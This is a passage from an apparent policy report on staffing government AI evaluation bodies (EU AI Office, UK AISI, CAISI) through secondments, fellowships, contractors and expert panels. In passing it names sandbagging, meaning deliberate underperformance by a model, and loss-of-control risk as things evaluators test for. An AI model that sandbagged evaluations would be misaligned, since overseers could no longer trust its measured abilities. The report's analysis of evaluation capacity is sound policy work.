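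The scheme still runs. In summer 2026 the European Commission sought an expert to work on AI cybersecurity, including that of general-purpose models, though in its IT department. Recruitment can be slow. The Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* invited applications for one AI Office post until 25 November 2025, with a start in the first quarter of 2026. In December the Commission advertised the same post again, with a start in the second quarter, possibly because the first round had produced no suitable candidate.

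The bigger limitation is which organizations can lend experts. Universities and national cyber agencies have good staff, but most people who have recently trained a frontier model work for companies.

### Borrowed staff at UK AISI

In the British civil service, a loan usually moves an official between departments, while a secondment brings in someone from another employer. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, advertised technical work on either basis for 12 to 24 months. Its careers page still mentioned secondments in November 2026, with a warning that secondees' benefits may differ from employees'. The home employer normally keeps paying a secondee and the department refunds some or all of the cost, but the institute has not published its own terms.

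It is also unclear how many secondees the institute has. Some staff described the job as a government "tour of duty", according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express, but many of them may have resigned from their old jobs first. All 15 institute staff on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list of exempt appointments had temporary contracts, which suggests that few of the institute's best-paid specialists are secondees.

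Most people from intelligence agencies already hold a high security clearance, so they can work with secret information about hostile groups almost from the first day. An academic who has just moved to Britain for a 12-month secondment may never become eligible for such work because of the two-year residence rule.

### American assignments and the Tech Force

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits, but not from companies. Borrowed staff must follow the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. They can keep a university salary above the federal pay ceiling, which could help CAISI attract senior researchers. But in 2013 the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which relies heavily on the Act, found that its 184 borrowed scientists each cost about $36,000 a year more than a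 permanent employee would have.

CAISI has used other temporary arrangements, though their scale is unclear. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest-researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits alongside federal jobs. By the end of September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. The Applied Systems team still took research associates through the National Academies, which run two application rounds a year. But that team mostly studies how AI systems perform in real use, so its associates would add little to the centre's testing of cyber or biological capabilities.

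The US Tech Force is far larger, and aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, announced it in December 2025. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that OPM finds and assesses candidates, while individual agencies hire and pay them. Most are therefore ordinary federal employees, in early-career roles with fixed terms. Particle.news' *U.S. Tech Force Launches to Hire 1,000 Early-Career Technologists*, an aggregator's summary, put their pay at roughly $130,000 to $195,000.

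More than 35,000 people had inquired about Tech Force by January, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). By May, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). If agencies keep adding about 88 people a month, as they did over those five months, the first 1,000 will be in place around May 2027, eight months after the original target.

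Federal officials blamed lengthy onboarding and the preference for military veterans. Security clearance is another likely cause, since LawAI says it takes an average recruit two to six months or more. Agencies can let people start on interim clearances while the full check continues, but they do so unevenly.

Very few of the 500 are likely to be evaluators. The programme mainly modernises government computer systems, and LawAI noted that the programme's listed projects did not include testing AI models, although such testing would fit its aims. CAISI could in principle take some of these engineers to build test environments, if it had the money to pay them.

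A fellow who wants to stay in government also needs a job to move into. LawAI suggested letting those who finish the programme take permanent posts without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. In *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, Newhouse (2026) reported in November on a House bill with a similar aim. OPM centrally selected finalists for the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the government closed in 2025. Over ten years, about half of the finalists never got a federal job, partly because agencies were slow and had to pay OPM $8,000 for each person they took.

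### Fellowships that donors pay for

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places specialists in AI and biotechnology with federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate*. Fellows receive $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gave a deadline of 30 August 2026 for the 2027 cohort.

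Horizon says that a large majority of its alumni stay in "policy and public service careers", but this includes people at think tanks, so it doesn't measure how many remain in government. The fellowship also trains people for policy work. A fellow on a Senate committee would not run tests, but might help write a law that gives CAISI more money or stronger powers, which could do more for testing than one extra engineer.

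The NobleReach Foundation places young technologists in public bodies. Its first cohort drew 250 applicants for 20 places, and later cohorts drew 1,300 and then 3,000, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. Many people early in their careers evidently want to try public service, but a testing body would still need to know whether any of them can already design a cyber evaluation or will stay long enough to learn.

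### How much work a short posting yields

A visitor does not contribute fully from the first day:

useful months = length of posting − months of vetting − months of learning

A 12-month posting leaves eight months of useful work if vetting takes two months and learning the job takes another two. In the table, one or two of these figures change at a time.

| Posting | Months of vetting | Months of learning | Useful months | Share of the posting |
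|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | 8 | 67% |
| 12 months, already cleared | 0 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 12 months, slow clearance | 6 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 24 months | 2 | 2 | 20 | 83% |

Extending a visitor's first posting by a year adds 12 productive months, compared with eight in the first year, so an extension is usually better than a new visitor. A body that relies on new visitors needs three 12-month postings every two years to have the equivalent of one fully productive visitor at all times, and permanent staff have to train each new arrival. Finishing the vetting before the posting starts avoids losing part of the posting to it, as long as the candidate and the home employer are willing to wait.

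Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that a year covers about three generations of frontier models, so an eight-month placement would cover about two. In that time, a visitor can build a simulated network, write a set of biology tasks or check a team's statistics, and colleagues can keep using the result. Eight months is too short to maintain a test suite or compare models over several years. Even so, a visitor straight from a frontier company may be more useful in that time than an employee who left one three years ago, especially on fine-tuning or sandbagging.

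A posting also works as a long job interview. The manager sees how the visitor handles a real evaluation, and the visitor learns whether the work justifies the pay cut. But this helps recruitment only if a permanent post is available before the visitor has to decide where to go next.

### Loans from companies

Separate US laws bar federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest and from accepting outside pay for their government work. These rules are awkward for technology workers, who receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. The Tech Force planned to bring in more than 100 managers from over 20 companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Many would be on unpaid leave from jobs they would return to.

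The Justice Department, in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), concluded that people who take leave from a company to work for the government can generally let their shares keep vesting. It reasoned that the shares are not payment for public service, because people earned them before joining the government and the company would treat someone on another kind of leave the same way. In the department's example, an award vests in 12 equal quarterly instalments, so a third of it vests during a year in government. With the $185,000 a year of equity assumed in the San Francisco pay comparison, the shares would nearly double the income of someone on the highest ordinary federal salary.

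The opinion leaves gaps that matter for testing frontier models. The department considered a large, publicly traded company and left out start-ups, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time. At OPM's request, it also assumed that participants would take no part in any matter affecting their own company. It did not examine how well that would work in practice.

Recusal would be difficult at a body like CAISI. In the earlier example of five developers releasing 20 models a year, an engineer on leave from one of them would have to stay away from four models. But a damaging finding about a rival's model could also help the engineer's own company. If ethics officials extended the recusal to direct competitors' models, the engineer might not be able to test any of the 20.

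Ethics lawyers criticised the arrangement. Richard Painter, who advised the White House under George W. Bush, said that advising the government on AI while holding AI shares "would have been a no-go" in those years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked whether the recruits would serve the public or their private employers. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, would not rule out conflicts of interest, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*.

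OPM defended the policy by arguing that nearly anyone it would want from the private sector has substantial deferred pay, and that making them give it up would be "unworkable". The experience of UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, supports part of this argument. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, when the company was worth about $4 billion. By spring 2026, it seemed the company could soon be worth $900 billion. Selling removed the conflict of interest, but few people would give up that much money for a temporary job.

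OPM's argument is stronger for frontier testing than for the Tech Force's main work. The administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government in 2025, and some of them could presumably have modernised the government's computer systems. The government has never had many people who have trained a frontier model. But most of the work in an evaluation does not require that experience, so the argument justifies borrowing only a few staff from AI companies.

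The few people seconded from AI companies could do useful work without seeing the most sensitive material. They could build scaffolds, secure the test machines and teach colleagues how to fine-tune a model. A testing body should not show them a rival's unreleased model or its own secret questions for future tests, because they will soon return to a company that would benefit from both.

### Loans from universities, governments and donors

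A university usually has no frontier model to protect, so its conflicts of interest are smaller. A professor may still consult for an AI company, own its shares or run a laboratory that depends on its grants and computing credits. Disclosure deals with most of these conflicts, because a manager who knows about the ties can assign the professor to another company's model. Academics also need to publish, which can clash with confidentiality, so both sides should agree before the work begins on what the academic can publish.

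Experts lent by national governments to the European Commission's AI Office raise a different concern. A French ministry, for example, has reason to want the French developer Mistral to succeed, and it would keep paying the salary of any expert it lent. The Commission forbids seconded experts to take instructions from any government, but the expert would still return to a job and a manager in Paris. The AI Office could easily avoid this conflict by assigning work on Mistral to someone else.

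Private donors may want governments to take a particular view of AI's risks, even if they do not sell AI. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, was financing Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms and towards rules that suited the leading companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had also invested in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a machine-compiled page whose figures may not be reliable, lists $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation.

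Supporters can answer that host offices choose their fellows and direct their work. The reporting did not show that a donor had dictated a decision. But a donor can still have influence by paying for specialists only in the subjects it cares about. A testing body could then have several people working on loss of control and nobody on fraud.

A second Politico report, in December 2023, described a more direct conflict of interest. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Such an intermediary may keep the companies from choosing individual fellows, but the fellows still know which companies fund them.

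A public body could remove much of the problem by paying its visiting staff itself. Ten fellows on Horizon's stipend would cost CAISI about $1.1 million a year, or 11 percent of its budget, so it has a strong incentive to accept free staff. If it does accept them, it should publish who pays each one and have permanent staff decide which risks to test and what the results mean.

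## Using contractors, expert panels and independent evaluators

A public body can pay other organisations to write tasks, recruit volunteers, attack a model's safeguards or run a whole evaluation, and it can ask outside scientists for advice. This lets it use people it could not hire because of its pay scale or nationality rules, but it still needs employees who can judge the quality of the work.

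### What the AI Office has bought

In 2025 the AI Office invited outside organisations to bid for technical work on AI safety worth €9,080,000, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. It split the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. The sixth covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents.

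Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors will hold workshops with the office to work out how each type of harm could happen and at what point a model becomes worrying. They will adapt public tests, build new ones that only the Commission can use, and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. On request, they will also do red-teaming or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The private tests are especially valuable because a developer can train a model on the answers to a public test, deliberately or by accident.

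FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does AI safety research and red-teaming, leads the group that won the weapons lot. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. Three subcontractors provide threat modelling, weapons expertise and engineering. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the sociotechnical work with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

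The tender is worth about €3 million a year over three years. At UK AISI's average cost of £264,000 (about €298,000) per employee, that would pay for about ten people. If the lots are equal, each would pay for fewer than two full-time people, and six organisations share the weapons lot. The tender is a useful addition to a safety unit of 38, but far short of a second testing team. It was also not especially quick to arrange, since the notice dates from before August 2025 and Technopolis held its first project meeting in January 2026.

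The Commission also wants a lasting European supplier of evaluations. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it acknowledges that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and it promises a call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity" that must cover cybersecurity. The Commission expects this capacity to be operational in 2027, according to its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The capacity would help developers meet their obligations and support the AI Office's supervision of them. Those two roles would be hard to combine if the developers controlled its income.

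### What UK AISI buys

UK AISI has a much larger technical team but still buys a lot of outside work. In January 2025 its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told suppliers that it was considering a three-year purchasing agreement worth £19.5 million. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) covers evaluations, code and human studies in fields from chemistry to criminology. The notice did not commit DSIT to going ahead. At £6.5 million a year, the agreement would have used about a tenth of the institute's present budget.

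The largest contract for evaluation work went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research non-profit, in July 2025. It pays £5 million, twice the department's original estimate, for research and tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations.

Some of the institute's other purchases are for work that doesn't call for permanent staff. It needed participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people (DSIT, 2025), but has no reason to employ hundreds of volunteers permanently. A six-month project on AI risks to critical infrastructure cost £348,959 (DSIT, 2026). Between October 2024 and March 2025, a contractor also ran a £2.3 million scheme for buying outside evaluations, which the institute hoped would "massively increase"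 the number of tests in its collection (DSIT, 2025).

Other contracts suggest that the government lacked staff it wanted. It paid a specialist organisation £720,000 to find and recruit experts for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). In June 2026 it gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue security and programme support at UK AISI because the work could not stop, according to DSIT (2026). A body that cannot change suppliers without interrupting its own programme has little bargaining power.

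Competition is also uneven, because many organisations can write cyber tasks but very few can judge how a government institute reasons about catastrophic risk. When UK AISI wanted a review of its methods for assessing risk, the department paid SaferAI £63,543 without inviting other bids, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons" (DSIT, 2025). That reason is believable here, although departments sometimes use such wording to save time on a small contract.

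Grant recipients usually propose their own research questions. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million, and its Alignment Project had more than £15 million at its launch in July 2025. Grants are good for finding methods that nobody at the institute has thought of, but they cannot supply a result by a model's release date. Anthropic is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so the institute has to keep that relationship separate from its tests of Anthropic's models.

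Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, makes it easier for the institute to use contractors. When a contractor writes a test in Inspect, the institute's engineers can change it and rerun it on the next model themselves. If the contractor used its own system, the institute might have to hire it again each time. The AI Office will get the same benefit from the software it buys under its sixth lot only if the other contractors' tests work with that software.

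### The AI Office's scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the AI Office a panel of independent scientists. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Every EU member state has at least one expert and no country has more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

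The European Commission (2025) sought applicants with up-to-date technical knowledge who would serve in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or a small group of associated European countries, which leaves up to 12 seats for others. The office can therefore take advice from a British or American scientist whom it could not normally hire.

Members of the European Commission's expert panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but they also exclude everyone employed at a frontier company and require academics who consult for one to give up the contract first.

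The panel's expertise includes capability evaluation, cyberattacks, misuse and measuring computing power, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), which has two research group leaders on the panel. The panel advises on methods and on which models count as systemic risks. It can also issue formal alerts, and the Commission can appoint its members to carry out Article 92 evaluations.

However, the members have other jobs. The University of Cambridge lists three current academics and two former colleagues among them. If each of the 60 members gave the office 20 days a year, they would provide 1,200 days, or 240 working weeks. That equals six full-time people spread over at least eight fields, and is a quarter of the work needed to test 20 models in four risk areas. Very few professors could drop their teaching for the four weeks before a release.

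Pay is unlikely to change this. The Commission usually pays outside experts about €450 a day for work such as judging research grants. At that rate, a panel member would earn €9,000 for 20 days, which is reasonable for advice but too little to persuade someone to leave a laboratory. The panel is most useful for challenging the office's methods and raising concerns that the office's staff have missed. It would do both less well if its members had run the tests.

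### One outsourced evaluation, step by step

In the earlier example, the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its model could not help an amateur make a pathogen, so it decides to pay a contractor for a test.

The office's staff first have to turn the doubt into a question that a test can answer. They might ask a contractor whether someone with a biology degree could use the model to correct the laboratory mistakes that usually stop beginners, because asking whether the model is dangerous would be too vague. If the office let the contractor choose the question, the contractor would probably choose one that suited its existing tests.

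The staff then write the specification, including how much computing the model may use, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. They should also insist that the contract promise the code and every transcript, because the office could not check a final report without them.

The contractor can do most of the work of building and running evaluations. SecureBio (2026) plans to fit its Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, into the Commission's assessments, write new tests to fill its gaps, and measure how human experts perform. An office with one or two biologists would take a long time to do the same work.

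When the results arrive, someone at the office has to judge whether the elicitation was adequate. Staff can read a random sample of transcripts and repeat some tasks with a larger budget, since rerunning everything would defeat the purpose of outsourcing. If a fault such as a broken tool spoiled 5 percent of the attempts, a sample of 60 would contain at least one spoiled attempt about 95 percent of the time. If it spoiled 1 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent. At half an hour each, 60 transcripts take one person most of a week. The reader also needs experience of getting good results from models, because the sample won't show a better method that the contractor never tried.

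An intelligence agency may know which technique a hostile group has been trying to learn, and giving a contractor a task based on that technique would reveal this secret. The office can instead give the contractor a similar but harmless task and have cleared staff write and run the secret version. The developer may also object to an outside company handling an unreleased model, especially if that company works for the developer's rivals.

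Finally, the office has to interpret the score. In the original study of the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists answered about 22 percent of the questions correctly. A model score of 40 percent indicates extensive virology knowledge, but a beginner using that model may still fail in the lab. The office could accept the result, order an uplift study or require the developer to reduce the risk. The contractor can explain the uncertainty, but the Commission has to make that choice and defend it in court.

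| Stage | Work a contractor can do | Work that must stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggest threats and existing tests | Choose the threat, the type of attacker and the result that would matter |
| Specification | Estimate time and cost | Set the computing budget, attempts, safeguards and rights to the data |
| Building and running | Write tasks, recruit volunteers, run the model | Arrange access to the model; write and run secret tasks |
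| Checking | Explain faults and repeat attempts | Judge whether elicitation was adequate |
| Decision | Explain the result and its uncertainty | Decide what it means and what to do |

### The smallest team that could do this

A body that covers four risk areas would need an estimated 12 people: a leader, one threat specialist for each area, two machine-learning researchers, two engineers, a statistician, a security engineer and a contract manager. This figure is based on the tasks above, and no public body has published one from experience.

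The minimum number of staff depends more on the range of skills needed than on the workload. If each outsourced test took three person-weeks of staff time, 80 tests a year would take 240 person-weeks, or six people working full-time, but six people could not cover all those skills. At six person-weeks per test, the work would occupy all 12 people full-time.

The team also needs extra posts to allow for departures. With 30 percent annual attrition and the delays assumed earlier, only about 74 percent of posts would be filled by a fully productive person at any time, so a body that needs 12 such people would need about 16 posts. Using the four extra posts for second threat specialists would provide cover when someone is ill or leaves. Outsourcing therefore reduces the team of 24 in the earlier example by a third to a half, but the remaining jobs are the hardest to fill.

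Those people should run some tests themselves, because someone who only reads other people's reports will gradually lose the ability to judge them. The AI Office has started to do this. It was one of three members that ran the cyber tests of AI agents in a joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a paper that the office's staff co-wrote on how much testing is enough. The office probably has enough technical staff to supervise contractors well, if its other legal duties leave them time.

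Governments can also share some of this work. The Record reported that, under the action plan, the AI Office will join an evaluation network that UK AISI coordinates. Two governments can divide the design of tests, but each still has to decide what a result means under its own law.

### A shortage that contracts do not remove

Contractors recruit from the same small group of people as governments do, and the same contractors work in both the US and Europe. SecureBio had a contract with CAISI before it won its European work. SaferAI reviewed UK AISI's methods and then joined the European weapons group. A second government that hires a busy supplier may only move its own tests ahead of someone else's. But when governments share a supplier, a test written for one can cost the next much less.

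Demand for outside evaluators rose sharply in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes external auditors. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If five developers each hosted four evaluators and used three more for an audit, they would need 35 people in total, as many as METR employs.

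The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds to the demand. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, and must give the AI Office any resulting reports. This gives the office extra evidence at no cost. But the code exempts a developer that searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The shortage of evaluators could therefore weaken the outside checks that the office most wants to rely on.

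More money should eventually bring in more people, and the 18 bids for UK AISI's cyber contract suggest that many organisations are willing to do such work, though the number of bids is weak evidence of their quality. Britain is also spending £10.5 million on a centre at the National Physical Laboratory to support companies that check AI systems, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). This may help in a few years, but until then the centre needs its own specialists. The planned EU evaluation capacity will also need specialists, just as the AI Office is trying to fill about 40 posts.

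### Evaluators who depend on the companies

An independent evaluator may rely on a developer for access, income or both. METR has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits, and it let OpenAI review its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Irregular, the security company that worked with UK AISI on computing budgets, has AI developers among its customers. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model, though neither arrangement shows that an evaluator has softened a result.

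A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat a sample of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and that the factories then polluted less.

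Governments could copy this by charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluators themselves. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, while nobody knows the true limit of a model's ability. Repeat checks also need skilled public staff. Evaluators paid from a central fund would still need access, and a legal power such as Article 92 is a better way to get it than relying on goodwill.

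The same article requires the experts the Commission appoints to be independent of AI providers. A contractor that also works for developers might fail that test, depending on how strictly the Commission reads it. SecureBio, a current supplier to the AI Office, could be affected because OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its tests. The Commission has promised to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the code of practice. Strict rules on income from developers would make the results more credible but leave fewer evaluators to choose from.

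### Private bodies or public staff

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a much larger role for private organisations. Governments would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to such a fast-changing technology.

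The argument is somewhat persuasive on expertise. A private body can pay market salaries, hire people of any nationality and make an offer within days, while the AI Office can do none of these. Gardhouse and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to public regulation, agree that governments struggle to provide the deep technical expertise needed to supervise AI agents.

But Ball concedes that the British and American institutes hired well, which suggests that the AI Office's difficulties are partly due to its own rules. METR already has most of the freedoms he values and still cannot find enough people. Ball also points out that so few companies build frontier models that the law can follow them without a huge increase in government capacity. That supports a small public team as much as his own proposal.

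The main objection to competition is that developers may choose the most lenient body, as American lenders did when they could choose their supervisor. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but government staff would have to operate them and would need to know enough about testing to recognise when a developer had earned a certificate too easily.

Defence contractors routinely handle secrets, and suppliers under UK AISI's planned agreement would have held sensitive government material. This weakens one argument for using public employees, that only they have the necessary security clearance. Another argument is that only they have the necessary independence, though theirs is imperfect because some will want jobs at the companies and their own governments may pressure them. FAR.AI's role in the European weapons lot carries a similar risk, because the US government could pressure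 an American contractor as it reportedly pressured American developers.

Public employees do not have to win the developer's next contract, and ministers or commissioners can hold them to account for a bad decision. These advantages matter most when choosing which threat to test for and judging the results, and much less when writing tasks or running thousands of attempts. Ball's possible safeguards include giving models to the government for national-security tests before release, so his plan would still need some public evaluators. The government would also need other staff to supervise the private bodies, and they would have to be skilled enough to find mistakes that well-paid private testers had missed.
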